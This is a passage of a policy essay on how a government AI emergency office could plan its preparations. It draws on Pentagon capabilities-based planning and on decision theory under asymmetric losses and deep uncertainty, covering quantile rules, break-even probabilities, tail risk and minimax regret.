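Officials had let the fears of one period dominate the list and then kept it for too long. The response to Katrina failed for a different reason, because an exercise had already pointed to the danger but the follow-up lacked funding, which a better list would not have fixed. Britain's inquiry into Covid-19 found a similar gap between assessing a risk and preparing for it.

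### Was the idea at fault?

Mike Pietrucha, an American air force officer, blamed the idea of capabilities-based planning itself. In a 2015 essay for USNI News, he argued that it had let the Pentagon stop studying real opponents and plan against a generic collection of weapons on a "flat, featureless Earth". His main example is a short-range stealth fighter. It could be excellent in Europe, which has plenty of protected airfields close to the likely fighting. But in a war with China, he considers Okinawa the only workable base for such aircraft, and Chinese missiles could destroy it, so range and payload would matter much more than stealth. A planner who asks only for "the ability to penetrate advanced air defences" cannot discover this difference.

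Pietrucha's argument is about whether a weapon is useful, but it also applies to how much of it to buy. A planner who knows that an enemy has 3,000 armoured vehicles can estimate how many missiles would stop them, but the goal of "precision strike" sets no limit on the number. Pietrucha also quotes a Pentagon official, Sharon Burke, who joked that capabilities-based planning meant not knowing who the enemy was but wanting "really big weapons programs, anyway".

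Other parts of his case are weaker. He lists enemies that capabilities-based planning failed to deter, from the Taliban to Russia in Ukraine, but he can't count the attacks it may have deterred, and some of these enemies would have been hard to deter under any method. He also lists wars whose outbreak surprised the United States, including Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War, but all three came before the 2001 review.

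Defenders of capabilities-based planning start from those surprises. The Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009) recalls that nobody mentioned Iraq when senators questioned Dick Cheney in March 1989, before he became defence secretary. Within two years he was running a war against it, with weapons such as the F-117 stealth aircraft that an earlier secretary had started without that war in mind. The editorial takes this as a success for broad capabilities. But Pietrucha uses the F-117 as an example of a good fit for a European battlefield. Engineers had designed it to get past Soviet air defences, and it also worked against Iraq, which had bought some of the same equipment. Both sides can therefore cite the F-117, which makes it weak evidence for either.

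The editorial also reports a practical objection from General James Mattis, who thought that planning without named threats might have reduced public support for the Pentagon, since voters find it hard to care about a nebulous "capability". The editorial itself favours a mix of the two approaches, close to what Davis had proposed.

The other defence of capabilities-based planning is that officials defined a sound idea badly and then added too much procedure. Gunzinger called JCIDS "a promising concept" that decayed into each service supporting the others' requirements in return for support for its own. Davis's definition requires choosing within a budget, but the council decided without a budget, so on this view JCIDS never really tested his method.

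### What would separate the two diagnoses

The problems with capabilities-based planning seem to come from the procedure, or from the services' independence, more than from the idea of planning without a named enemy. Services were already writing duplicate and incompatible requirements under the threat-based system before 2003. From about 2009 Robert Gates, the next defence secretary, returned to planning against specific countries, but JCIDS continued, and so did the complaints about slow reviews and weak priorities.

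One of the 2008 audit's findings does support Pietrucha's argument. The combatant commands, which had plans for fighting specific opponents in specific places, sponsored only 12 of the 90 proposals. The services, looking further ahead, tended to ask for the "next generation" of whatever they already had. The commands knew the most about real enemies, but they had the least influence on the process, regardless of what its official scenarios contained.

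That suggests a better test than arguing over the F-117. Researchers could compare the commands' 12 proposals with the services' 60 and check how many of the resulting systems the forces later used in combat, how much they cost, and how often the services had to redesign them for a place or enemy they had not considered. The results would strongly support Pietrucha if the commands' proposals did much better after allowing for their shorter time horizons, and would strongly support the defenders if the two sets did about the same.

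The new system will be less helpful as a test because it makes two changes at once. It derives its problems from a national strategy concerned with particular rivals, and it ties the ranking to money. If it does better than JCIDS, Pietrucha can attribute the improvement to planning against specific enemies again, and defenders of Davis can attribute it to the link with the budget.

The defenders' argument also has a weakness, because they can excuse any failure by saying that officials left out an essential step. The armed services had good reason to leave out the hard choice, since each would have lost something by it, and other organisations have the same incentive. If organisations regularly adopt the scenarios and skip the budgeting, a government should treat that as a predictable problem with the method and guard against it from the start.

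The evidence counts more heavily against the procedure, but Pietrucha is right that a broad label can hide important differences, as "penetrating air defences" does when it covers both Europe and the Pacific. "Containment" does the same for the AI emergency office, because a tool that finds stolen model files on a British company's servers may be useless against a system that has rented computers in five other countries.

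### Faults that an AI office could copy

An AI emergency office would be especially likely to let sponsors define their own needs, because a cyber security agency, a health ministry and the AI laboratories know more about their fields than a new office would. Each will probably describe the country's greatest need as more of what it already provides. Like the Pentagon's boards, an office with 12 reviewers would read proposals from organisations many times its size and lack the expertise to challenge their costs.

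Giving the office control of some money would probably help even more than adding staff. The government could hold back a tenth of its AI preparation budget and release it only for the highest-ranked problems, as the Pentagon now does on a larger scale. It could also publish how many proposals the office turns down, since a year without rejections would be an early warning that the office had stopped choosing among proposals.

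Failing to set priorities is a danger even when the analysis is good. Ministers could endorse all 65 response capabilities that Mengesha and colleagues list without giving anything up, and each department could then claim that its own project was an official priority.

Speed matters more for AI than it did for most weapons. The emergency office has 731 days to get ready, so if it took 852 days to approve what to buy, the approval would come four months too late. Even the 174-day median in the sponsors' own records is long for AI. If the length of the software tasks that AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will triple in that time, so the reviewers may approve a tool for a threat that has changed since the sponsor described it.

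Exempting the office from normal rules would be a risky way to solve this, as missile defence showed. A safer compromise would be a fast route for small or urgent purchases, with a spending limit, and ordinary review for expensive projects such as a secure data centre. The exemption should also expire unless parliament renews it, because the missile agency kept much of its freedom for 18 years before the Pentagon tightened control. On both routes, the office should record from the start when each proposal arrives and when someone decides on it, because the Joint Staff spent years defending or reforming its process without being able to measure how long it took.

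Scenarios also become outdated faster. The homeland security list became lopsided because officials wrote it soon after a shocking attack, and a list of AI emergencies written in December 2026 could easily overemphasize that autumn's worries about software flaws and technology outages. The office could give each scenario an expiry date, perhaps a year away, by which it must rewrite the scenario or argue for keeping it. Different people should do some of the rewriting, since those who wrote a scenario are the least likely to notice that it is out of date.

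## How unequal losses move the planning assumption

However good its scenarios are, the emergency office must still decide how large to make each response capability. That decision depends on how probable the different levels of AI capability are and on whether making the response capability too large or too small would do more harm.

People routinely adjust their plans when one mistake would be worse than its opposite. Lee's *Loss Functions in Time Series Forecasting* (2007) repeats some everyday examples from the economist Clive Granger. Reaching an airport ten minutes late is much worse than reaching it ten minutes early, and a lecture room with ten seats too few is worse than one with ten too many. A sensible traveller therefore leaves home earlier than the best estimate of the journey time requires. Statisticians have worked out how much earlier, and their answer also applies to safety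 preparations, with some cautions.

### Preparing one step at a time

Suppose the office measures AI capability in small steps and prepares for them in order. Each step that AI reaches but the office hasn't prepared for adds a loss of *u*, and each step that the office has prepared for but AI doesn't reach adds a loss of *o*.

The office has prepared up to level *x* and is considering one more step. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that AI capability ends up at or below *x*. With that chance the extra step is a waste and costs *o*. With the remaining chance, 1 − *F*(*x*), the office will need the step, and having it saves *u*. The step is worth taking as long as

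*u* × (1 − *F*(*x*)) > *o* × *F*(*x*).

Each step makes *F*(*x*) larger, so the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The office should stop when they are equal, and rearranging gives

*F*(*x*) = *u* / (*u* + *o*).

The planning assumption with the lowest expected loss is therefore the *u*/(*u* + *o*) quantile of AI capability. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) derives this result for forecasts in general. Christoffersen and Diebold point out that it holds for any probability distribution, because a planner can draw the curve *F* and read off the quantile.

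| Cost of under-preparation to cost of over-preparation | Best planning assumption | Chance that AI exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | median | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% quantile | 25% |
| 9 to 1 | 90% quantile | 10% |
| 99 to 1 | 99% quantile | 1% |

Whether to prepare for the median or the worst credible capability depends on how bad under-preparation is relative to over-preparation. A planner who uses a 10% probability floor to decide what is credible is acting as if under-preparation were nine times as bad. Preparing for the median treats the two mistakes as equally bad, and a planner who does so should have to defend that assumption.

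The ratio also differs between preparations. A standby contract with a security firm costs little if the office never uses it, so the office might reasonably size it for the 99% quantile. It might size a permanent laboratory with expensive computers for only the 75% quantile. One office can therefore plan for several levels of AI capability at once without contradicting itself.

The best quantile to assume doesn't depend on the unit used to measure AI capability, provided that the ratio of the losses from underestimating and overestimating capability is the same at every level. This follows from a theorem in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), which covers any stretching or squeezing of the scale. The result is useful because capability may have no natural unit. Going from 40-hour software tasks to 80-hour tasks is one step if the office counts doublings and 40 steps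 if it counts hours. An average does depend on the unit, since the average number of doublings and the average number of hours generally point to different AI systems.

### Why the mode is almost never right

Gneiting also describes the losses that would make the mode the right choice. The loss is zero if the outcome falls within a small distance of the forecast and a fixed amount otherwise. The best forecast is then the one with the most probability within that distance, and it becomes the mode as the distance shrinks to zero. An archer who wins a prize only for hitting the bullseye faces losses like these. The emergency office doesn't, because preparations that are slightly too weak do much less harm than preparations that are far too weak.

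Planning around the most likely value, the mode, is harmless when the probability distribution is symmetric with a single peak, since the mode, median and mean are then the same number. Granger proved in 1969 that if the losses are also symmetric, this number is the best forecast under fairly mild conditions. Neither the distribution nor the losses are symmetric here, because forecasts of AI arrival dates have a long right tail and the losses from under- and over-preparation are rarely equal.

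An office that planned around the most likely year in Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast would have prepared for top-expert AI by December 2028. Since he gave such AI only a 27% chance of arriving by then, the office would have been planning at about his 73% quantile for AI capability. That is the right choice if the loss from under-preparing is 2.7 times the loss from over-preparing, but nobody had chosen that ratio. If the office had used the most likely presidential term instead of the most likely year, it would have prepared for weaker AI.

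Experts asked for their "best prediction" may report the mode without the asker realizing it. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that forecasters asked this way may report means, medians, modes or even cautious quantiles. Two experts with identical beliefs can then appear to disagree.

Scoring forecasts afterwards doesn't necessarily show which forecaster is best informed. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters over 100,000 days. The first knew how the prices were generated and reported the true mean each day, while an optimist always said 5 and a pessimist always said 0.05. The pessimist narrowly won on average absolute error, with 0.96 against 0.97 for the informed forecaster, and the optimist won on error relative to the forecast. The informed forecaster lost on both scores because the mean doesn't minimize the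 expected error under either one. The office should therefore tell its forecasters which quantile it wants and score them on that quantile.

### The margin grows with the uncertainty

In the same 1969 work, Granger showed that when losses are unequal, the best forecast of a normally distributed quantity is its mean plus a constant margin, so the best point to act on is deliberately biased. His result assumed that the uncertainty stays the same over time. Christoffersen and Diebold removed that assumption and found that the margin has to rise and fall with the uncertainty.

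For a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the usual measure of spread, the best planning assumption is

*x* = *μ* + *z* × *σ*,

where *z* depends only on the cost ratio. It is 0 when the costs are equal, 0.67 at 3 to 1, 1.28 at 9 to 1 and 2.33 at 99 to 1. Doubling the uncertainty doubles the margin, even if the central estimate hasn't moved.

If under-preparation is nine times as bad as over-preparation, adding this margin cuts the expected loss by 56% compared with planning on the mean. The margin grows slowly with the ratio, so someone who thinks under-preparation is 99 times as bad would add only about one more standard deviation.

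Suppose the office's forecasters expect the length of the software tasks that AI can finish to double five times by December 2028, from about 40 hours to 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks. If the standard deviation is 1.5 doublings, the margin at a loss ratio of 9 to 1 is 1.9 doublings, and the office should prepare for tasks of about two and a half working years. If the standard deviation is three doublings, the margin is 3.8 doublings and the task length is more than nine working years. Because the scale counts doublings, twice the margin multiplies the task length by about 14 instead of about 4. Under these losses, the office therefore has reason to prepare for more capable AI if, as some critics say, nobody knows where AI is heading.

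A fixed margin written into law would work badly. Christoffersen and Diebold compared the best forecast with one that always adds the margin suited to average uncertainty. In unusually calm periods, the fixed margin does worse than no margin at all. If errors in one direction are nine times as bad as errors in the other, the fixed margin becomes worse than none once the standard deviation falls below about a third of its usual level.

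The office also needs a larger margin for preparations with longer lead times. If the main uncertainty is how fast AI is improving, the spread of possible outcomes grows roughly in proportion to the lead time. A preparation that takes two years then needs about four times the margin of one that takes six months.

All of this assumes that the tenth missing step adds as much loss as the first. Christoffersen and Diebold also solved a case where loss grows roughly exponentially on one side of the forecast and linearly on the other. The best margin is then proportional to *σ*², so doubling the uncertainty quadruples the margin. This pattern of loss may fit a rogue AI system better, since a system that gets past the first defences can copy itself and become harder to stop.

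### Keeping the forecast and the margin apart

Asking forecasters for a biased forecast would cause two problems, even if the best point to act on is biased.

One error is to count the safety margin twice. Suppose the forecasters worry about under-preparation and report their 90% quantile as their expectation without saying so. The minister then adds another 1.28 standard deviations for the same reason. The office now has a margin of 2.56 standard deviations, which would be right if the loss from under-preparation were about 190 times the loss from over-preparation, but neither the forecasters nor the minister believe it is.

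The forecasters' work is also hard to check. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, show that a forecast that looks irrational may be the sensible choice of someone with unequal losses. They assume that the forecaster is competent and work out which ratio of losses would explain the record. In the simplest case, if outcomes stay at or below the forecasts 90% of the time, the record implies that the forecaster treats forecasting too low as nine times as bad as forecasting too high by the same amount. But a forecaster who is too alarmed could leave the same record. With enough data, Elliott and colleagues can also test whether the forecaster made good use of the available information. When they tested forecasts of government budget deficits by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, allowing for unequal losses significantly changed some of the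 results. Forecasts of AI capability rarely have a long enough record for such a test.

The office should therefore publish its forecasters' honest median and a few other quantiles, and state the ratio of losses and the margin in the plan. Critics could then dispute the forecast and the ratio separately. The forecast should depend on evidence, but a parliament can properly debate how much worse it is to be caught unprepared. Separating the two also removes a motive to exaggerate, because a forecaster who wants more caution can argue publicly for a higher ratio.

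### Preparations that are all or nothing

Some preparations are all-or-nothing. The government either passes a law or doesn't, and half a secure data centre is useless. Planners then need to work out how probable the danger must be for the preparation to be worthwhile.

Let a measure cost *C*, and suppose that it averts a share *r* of a loss *L*. If the loss would otherwise happen with probability *p*, the measure averts *p* × *r* × *L* on average. It pays when this exceeds the cost, which means when

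*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

This is the quantile rule in another form. In Lee's general version, a planner should act when the probability exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed alarm. Here a false alarm wastes *C* and a missed alarm forgoes *rL* − *C*, so the sum is *rL*.

Suppose a containment centre costs $2 billion and would avert a fifth of a $200 billion loss. The break-even probability of that loss is 2 / (0.2 × 200), or 5%. A critic who puts the probability at 2% should oppose the centre, and a developer who puts it at 30% should support it. If the government can get the same protection for $0.2 billion, the break-even falls to 0.5% and both should support it.

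| | Critic (2%) | Developer (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss averted | $0.8 billion | $12 billion |
| Net benefit if the centre costs $2 billion | −$1.2 billion | $10 billion |
| Net benefit if the centre costs $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $11.8 billion |

The critic and the developer still disagree by a factor of 15 about the danger, but that affects the decision only if the centre costs between $0.8 billion and $12 billion. An official with a limited research budget might learn more by looking for cheaper designs than by trying to settle the disagreement about forecasts.

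In this formula, *p* is the probability of the loss, which can be much lower than the probability that AI becomes capable of causing it. If the developer's 30% is the chance of an AI system that could cause the disaster, and such a system would have a one in ten chance of causing it, then *p* is only 3% and the developer should oppose the expensive centre too. Estimates of the share *r* can also be too high, because sponsors tend to be optimistic about their own projects. If the centre would avert only a twentieth of the loss, the break-even probability rises from 5% to 20%.

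### How large is the loss?

The loss, *L*, is often the hardest number to agree on. A very bad cyber attack might cause a $200 billion loss, but some of the dangers that worry developers could kill large numbers of people, and ordinary cost-benefit methods give those deaths enormous weight.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value of about $10 million that American government agencies place on preventing a death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than average yearly output per person. The paper compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

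His main example assumes a 1% risk of human extinction from AI over ten years. It also assumes that spending could in principle remove half of that risk, and that spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best budget is then 15.8% of output a year. With a risk of 0.5% it is 8.3%, and in most of the cases he tries it is at least 1%. He places no value on future generations in these calculations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise find that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks, including AI.

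Jones's figures are a good argument against dismissing AI safety as too speculative for a serious budget, but they don't reliably show how large that budget should be, because nobody has measured how much a given sum would reduce extinction risk. Jones tries a wide range of values for this reduction and finds that spending little or nothing is best when the risk is low and the available measures don't work well. An official should therefore look for some evidence that a measure works before quoting the 15.8%.

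Other people think too much caution would be the deadlier mistake. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

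Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and says a full verdict would need other considerations. His formula also gives the same answer if the launch is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years, though most people would surely refuse those terms. When he assumes that safety improves over time, waiting is often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

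The lost benefits Bostrom counts matter for preparations that slow AI down, such as a pause or a strict licensing system, but hardly at all for hiring investigators, updating hospital software or rehearsing an evacuation. Bostrom and Jones therefore disagree about much less than the gap between their numbers suggests, and the office can go ahead with many preparations without settling their dispute.

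### When preparing does harm

Over-preparation can do harm beyond the money spent on it, and not only through delay. Restricting powerful AI models to a few companies concentrates power, and false alarms make a minister less credible. Governments can also keep emergency powers after the emergency ends or use them for political gain.

All these harms belong in *o*. If the loss per step is 9 for under-preparation and 1 for over-preparation, the office should plan for the 90% quantile. If the side effects raise the loss from over-preparation to 6, the best plan falls to the 60% quantile. If over-preparation is the worse mistake, the office should plan below the median, so assuming more AI capability is not always the cautious choice.

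Side effects can also make a cheap measure not worth adopting. Suppose a shutdown power costs only $0.2 billion to set up and would avert the same fifth of a $200 billion loss, but mistaken shutdowns or lost investment would do $10 billion of harm if the danger never arrives. The government gains $39.8 billion if the danger comes and loses $10.2 billion if it doesn't. The break-even probability is 10.2 / (10.2 + 39.8), or about 20%, compared with 0.5% without the side effects. The critic who puts the probability at 2% should now oppose the measure.

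Putting a money value on the harm from concentrated power is largely guesswork. The office can still reduce that harm with built-in safeguards, such as powers that expire, a judge's approval for their use, and compensation for companies that an official shuts down by mistake. These add to *C* but can lower the break-even, because they reduce a much larger cost.

### Returns that diminish

The first few engineers in a new office will probably fix the worst weaknesses, and the hundredth will add much less. A single break-even figure for a large package hides this. Suppose that the $2 billion containment centre does come in four parts after all, each costing $0.5 billion, and that together they avert the same 20% of a $200 billion loss:

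| Part | Share of the loss it averts | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14% | 1.8% |
| Second | 4% | 6.3% |
| Third | 1.5% | 16.7% |
| Fourth | 0.5% | 50% |

The critic at 2% opposed the whole package but should support the first part. The developer at 30% supported the whole package but should refuse the fourth part, because it costs $0.5 billion and averts $0.3 billion in losses on average. Anyone who proposes a large preparation should therefore have to give a separate price for each part that can work separately, also because sponsors have an obvious reason to bundle weak parts with strong ones.

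Preparations that are worth little without each other, such as a team to find a rogue system and a means of disconnecting it, should count as one purchase.

### When the worst cases have no limit

Every calculation so far has multiplied losses by probabilities and added them up. This can fail if extreme losses grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink. Suppose each disaster on an endless list is twice as bad as the one before and half as likely. Each adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the total has no limit.

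The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change might be like this. His "dismal theorem", the central result of *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), starts from the fact that researchers have to use limited data to estimate how widely outcomes can vary. Even if outcomes would follow a normal distribution once the true spread was known, averaging over all the spreads that are still possible gives a Student's *t* distribution, in which extreme values are much more likely.

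In Weitzman's model, the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size, while the value of having something left to live on rises exponentially. The value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so there is no upper limit on how much people should give up today to secure a little consumption in the future. More data can postpone this result but never prevent it, because no finite record contains enough catastrophes to determine the probability of the worst ones.

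The theorem affects even modest plans. If a forecaster has only about three observations to estimate the spread from, the margin at a loss ratio of 9 to 1 rises from 1.28 to 1.64 times the estimated spread. At 99 to 1 it nearly doubles, from 2.33 to 4.54. The loss ratio therefore matters a good deal here, though it made fairly little difference with a normal distribution.

A planner can get rid of the infinity by assuming a limit on losses. Weitzman set this limit using a number for how much a society values its survival relative to its yearly consumption, but he warned that the answer then depends on where the planner puts the limit. Nobody knows whether survival is worth closer to 100 or 1,000 times yearly consumption. His formula implies that, to remove a 0.5% risk of a life-ending catastrophe, people should give up a third of their consumption at the lower value and 83% at the higher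 one.

Weitzman didn't claim to know how much caution this justified. He listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes but found climate change more worrying. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted that extreme events can matter enormously but thought Weitzman's theorem needed unusual assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected that Weitzman's way of valuing consumption would have society spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the power of a million. People accept some tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

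He also used the output of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to check how extreme real economic disasters have been. The dismal theorem would hold only if extreme declines were more common than this record suggested or people were much more averse to risk than economists usually assume. This evidence is less reassuring for AI than for climate change, because wars and commodity price shocks caused most of the worst declines and no historical record could include human extinction.

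Nordhaus's most useful point for a planner is that the theorem doesn't involve a choice between policies. If no available policy could stop the largest asteroids, they add to the expected loss but don't change what a government should do about asteroids. Similarly, an AI system too powerful for any emergency office to contain is no reason to enlarge the office. It may be a strong reason to prevent anyone from building the system, which is a different policy with a different value of *r*.

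The quantile rule still works with heavy tails for a related reason. If each missing step adds a fixed loss, the losses from two plans that differ by ten steps can never differ by more than ten times the larger of *u* and *o*. The office can therefore compare the plans even when the expected loss of both is infinite. This no longer holds if each further step that AI gets ahead of the defences adds more harm than the last. Break-even calculations are more sensitive to extreme losses because they use *L* directly. Raising *L* from $200 billion to $200 trillion cuts the break-even for the $2 billion centre from 5% to 0.005%. Almost any measure would pass at that level, including measures that work against each other.

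*The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) concluded that no universal rule determines when to trust cost-benefit analysis. An earlier draft by Nordhaus suggests a practical check, using the example of how far from a fault line people may build. A planner calculates the safe distance while ignoring earthquakes with less than a 1% chance of happening in a year, then repeats the calculation with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. The most extreme earthquakes determine the decision if the distance keeps growing, say from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, but not if it settles at, say, 200 metres.

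The emergency office could do the same with the number of data centres it must be able to isolate at once. If that number settles, the office can use the quantile rule with some confidence. If it keeps rising, the decision depends on the probabilities forecasters are least able to estimate, and the government may do better with a decision rule that needs no probabilities.

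## Choosing when the parties share no probabilities

The quantile rule and the break-even formula both need a probability, and the critic and the developer may never agree on one. Statisticians and economists have studied this problem since about 1950. Some of their rules use no probabilities, while others use several. One small table can show where these rules lead to different choices.

Suppose the emergency office has three possible plans, and AI progress until December 2028 is either slow or fast. The invented figures below count everything the country loses, including the cost of the plan, its side effects and the harm AI still does.

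| Plan | Loss if progress is slow | Loss if progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 100 |
| Medium | 5 | 40 |
| Full | 20 | 25 |

Decision theorists agree that a planner can drop a plan if another does better in one future and at least as well in all the others. This rule eliminates none of the plans here, because in any pair, each plan does better than the other in one of the two futures.

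### Three rules, three answers

The statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule that looks only at the worst loss each plan can produce. Those losses are 100, 40 and 25, so the worst-case rule picks the full plan. (Economists usually call the rule maximin, because they count gains instead of losses.)

In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed comparing each plan with the best plan for the future that actually arrives. The difference is the plan's regret. If progress is slow, the light plan is best with a loss of 1, so the full plan's regret is 20 − 1 = 19. If progress is fast, the full plan is best and the light plan's regret is 100 − 25 = 75. Savage's rule, minimax regret, picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

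| Plan | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Medium | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| Full | 19 | 0 | 19 |

This time the medium plan wins because it is within 15 of the best plan in both futures, though it is not the best in either.

Someone who does assign a probability *p* to fast progress can calculate expected losses instead. The expected loss is 1 + 99*p* for the light plan, 5 + 35*p* for the medium one and 20 + 5*p* for the full one. The light plan is best when *p* is below 6.25%, the medium plan from there to 50%, and the full plan above 50%. A critic who puts the chance at 10% should want the medium plan, and a developer who puts it at 60% should want the full one.

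### How a hopeless future can decide everything

The worst-case rule ignores how unlikely the worst case is. If fast progress had a 1% chance, the full plan would lose about 20 on average and the light plan about 2, but the rule would still pick the full plan, even if the chance were one in a million.

The worst-case rule also depends heavily on which futures the planner lists. Suppose an official adds a runaway future in which AI does 200 of harm whatever the office does. Each plan's loss in that future is 200 plus its loss under slow progress, so the losses are 201, 205 and 220. These are now the worst losses in the table, so an office following the worst-case rule would switch from the full plan to the light one, preparing less because a more frightening future was added. Under minimax regret, it would still choose the medium plan, because the regrets in the runaway future are 0, 4 and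 19, the same as under slow progress.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a main attraction of minimax regret. They also compared the rules on problems with two equally likely futures and three choices, with each cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret, which is only about 4% lower.

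Regret also depends on which futures are listed, though less absurdly. If the official instead adds a very fast future in which the plans lose 300, 150 and 60, the medium plan's largest regret rises to 90 and the full plan becomes the choice. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under fairly mild conditions, when a planner is choosing a single quantity, such as the size of a budget, at most two of the listed futures determine the answer under either rule. Officials who adopt these rules to avoid arguing about probabilities may therefore end up arguing about which extreme futures to include.

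### A plan that nobody picks

Minimax regret has a fault of its own. Suppose a contractor proposes a fourth plan, a huge one that loses 60 if progress is slow and only 5 if it is fast. The best possible result under fast progress is now 5 instead of 25, so every other plan's regret in that future goes up by 20:

| Plan | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 95 | 95 |
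| Medium | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Full | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Huge | 59 | 0 | 59 |

Adding the huge plan moves the choice from the medium plan to the full one, though nobody picks the huge plan and the medium and full plans are unchanged. Decision theorists say the rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The original table already had this problem. With only the medium and full plans on offer, each has a largest regret of 15, so they tie. The medium plan won because including the light plan, which nobody picked either, raised the full plan's largest regret above the medium plan's.

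This invites gaming, because Anderson and Zachary prove that if a plan is the single best one in at least one future, someone can make it win by adding the right option. The office's director, who wants the full plan, need only add an expensive proposal that would work very well against fast AI. A minister who wants the light plan has a harder job, because the added option would have to make a profit of more than 70 if progress is slow, and few emergency preparations do that.

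Minimax regret can also select different purchases depending on whether they are judged separately or together. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner considers two identical projects. Building one costs 3 if it turns out not to be needed, and leaving it out costs 4 if it is. Judged separately, each project is built, because 3 is less than 4. Judged together, building neither risks 8, building both risks 6 and building only one risks 4, so the rule picks one of them. An office that reviews proposals one by one could therefore buy twice as much as an office that reviews the whole plan. This matters in practice because Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", in its yearly review of which electricity network projects to start.

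Measuring each plan against the median result in each future, instead of the best one, helps a little by making extreme proposals less influential. With the huge plan on the list, the medium and full plans then tie. But Anderson and Zachary show that any reasonably smooth rule based on regrets either responds to irrelevant plans or makes the same choices as minimising expected loss under some set of probabilities, so no such rule can ignore irrelevant plans and also avoid probabilities.

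### Manski's defence

The economist Charles Manski has defended the use of minimax regret in public policy for more than twenty years. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the field, describes expected regret as the mainstream approach in theoretical work on policy choice.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticizes "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can support. He thinks researchers should report the range of results that the evidence allows, even if the range is wide. A planner who has only a range still has to act, and needs a rule that does tolerably well across all of it.

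The worst-case rule is also meant to do that, but Manski thinks it does so badly because it can make evidence useless. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well an existing policy works but has only voting results to judge a new one by. However many people vote for the new policy, it could still turn out worse, so the worst-case rule, which Savage called "ultrapessimistic", always keeps the old one. Minimax regret switches if enough people vote for the change. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) points out that a decision with low maximum regret is close to the best one in every listed future.

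Regret also gives a planner a reason to diversify. A public health agency that does not know which of two treatments is better would divide patients between them under minimax regret, but give everyone the same one under the worst-case rule. The office could similarly choose a level of spending between those of two plans. If losses change in proportion to spending, a plan a little over a third of the way from medium to full has a largest regret of 9.5, compared with 15 for the medium plan. Under the worst-case rule, the office would still choose the full plan. Proportionality is a generous assumption, though, because some measures, such as a shutdown law, are useless if only partly enacted.

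Manski concludes that dependence on irrelevant alternatives is not a sound reason to reject minimax regret. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the objection in 1954, and *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that Chernoff's whole argument was a short passage about how he felt a reasonable rule should behave. Manski cares much more about whether a rule leads to good results than about whether someone's choices would be consistent across different hypothetical sets of options.

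That reply works better for a doctor than for a government buyer. Nobody invents a fake treatment to influence a doctor's calculation, but contractors and departments submit the plans an emergency office chooses from, so they could add one to influence the result. If the office uses minimax regret, it should fix the list of plans before calculating regret and include only plans it could carry out. It should also check whether removing any losing plan changes the winner.

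The other weak point is the list of futures. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied the rule to climate policy and found that it favoured a low discount rate of 2% a year, which gives considerable weight to harm in the distant future. They built on an earlier analysis that assumed one of six well-known climate models was correct. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, now say that nothing justifies that assumption.

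They suggest giving each future a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1 to show how firmly it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1, so a planner can raise one without lowering the others. The planner multiplies each regret by the future's degree of membership and then applies the rule as before. If slow progress has a membership of 1, the rule selects the medium plan until the membership of fast progress falls to about 0.05, and then it selects the light plan. An official can therefore no longer decide the outcome by adding a far-fetched future, unless the losses in it are enormous.

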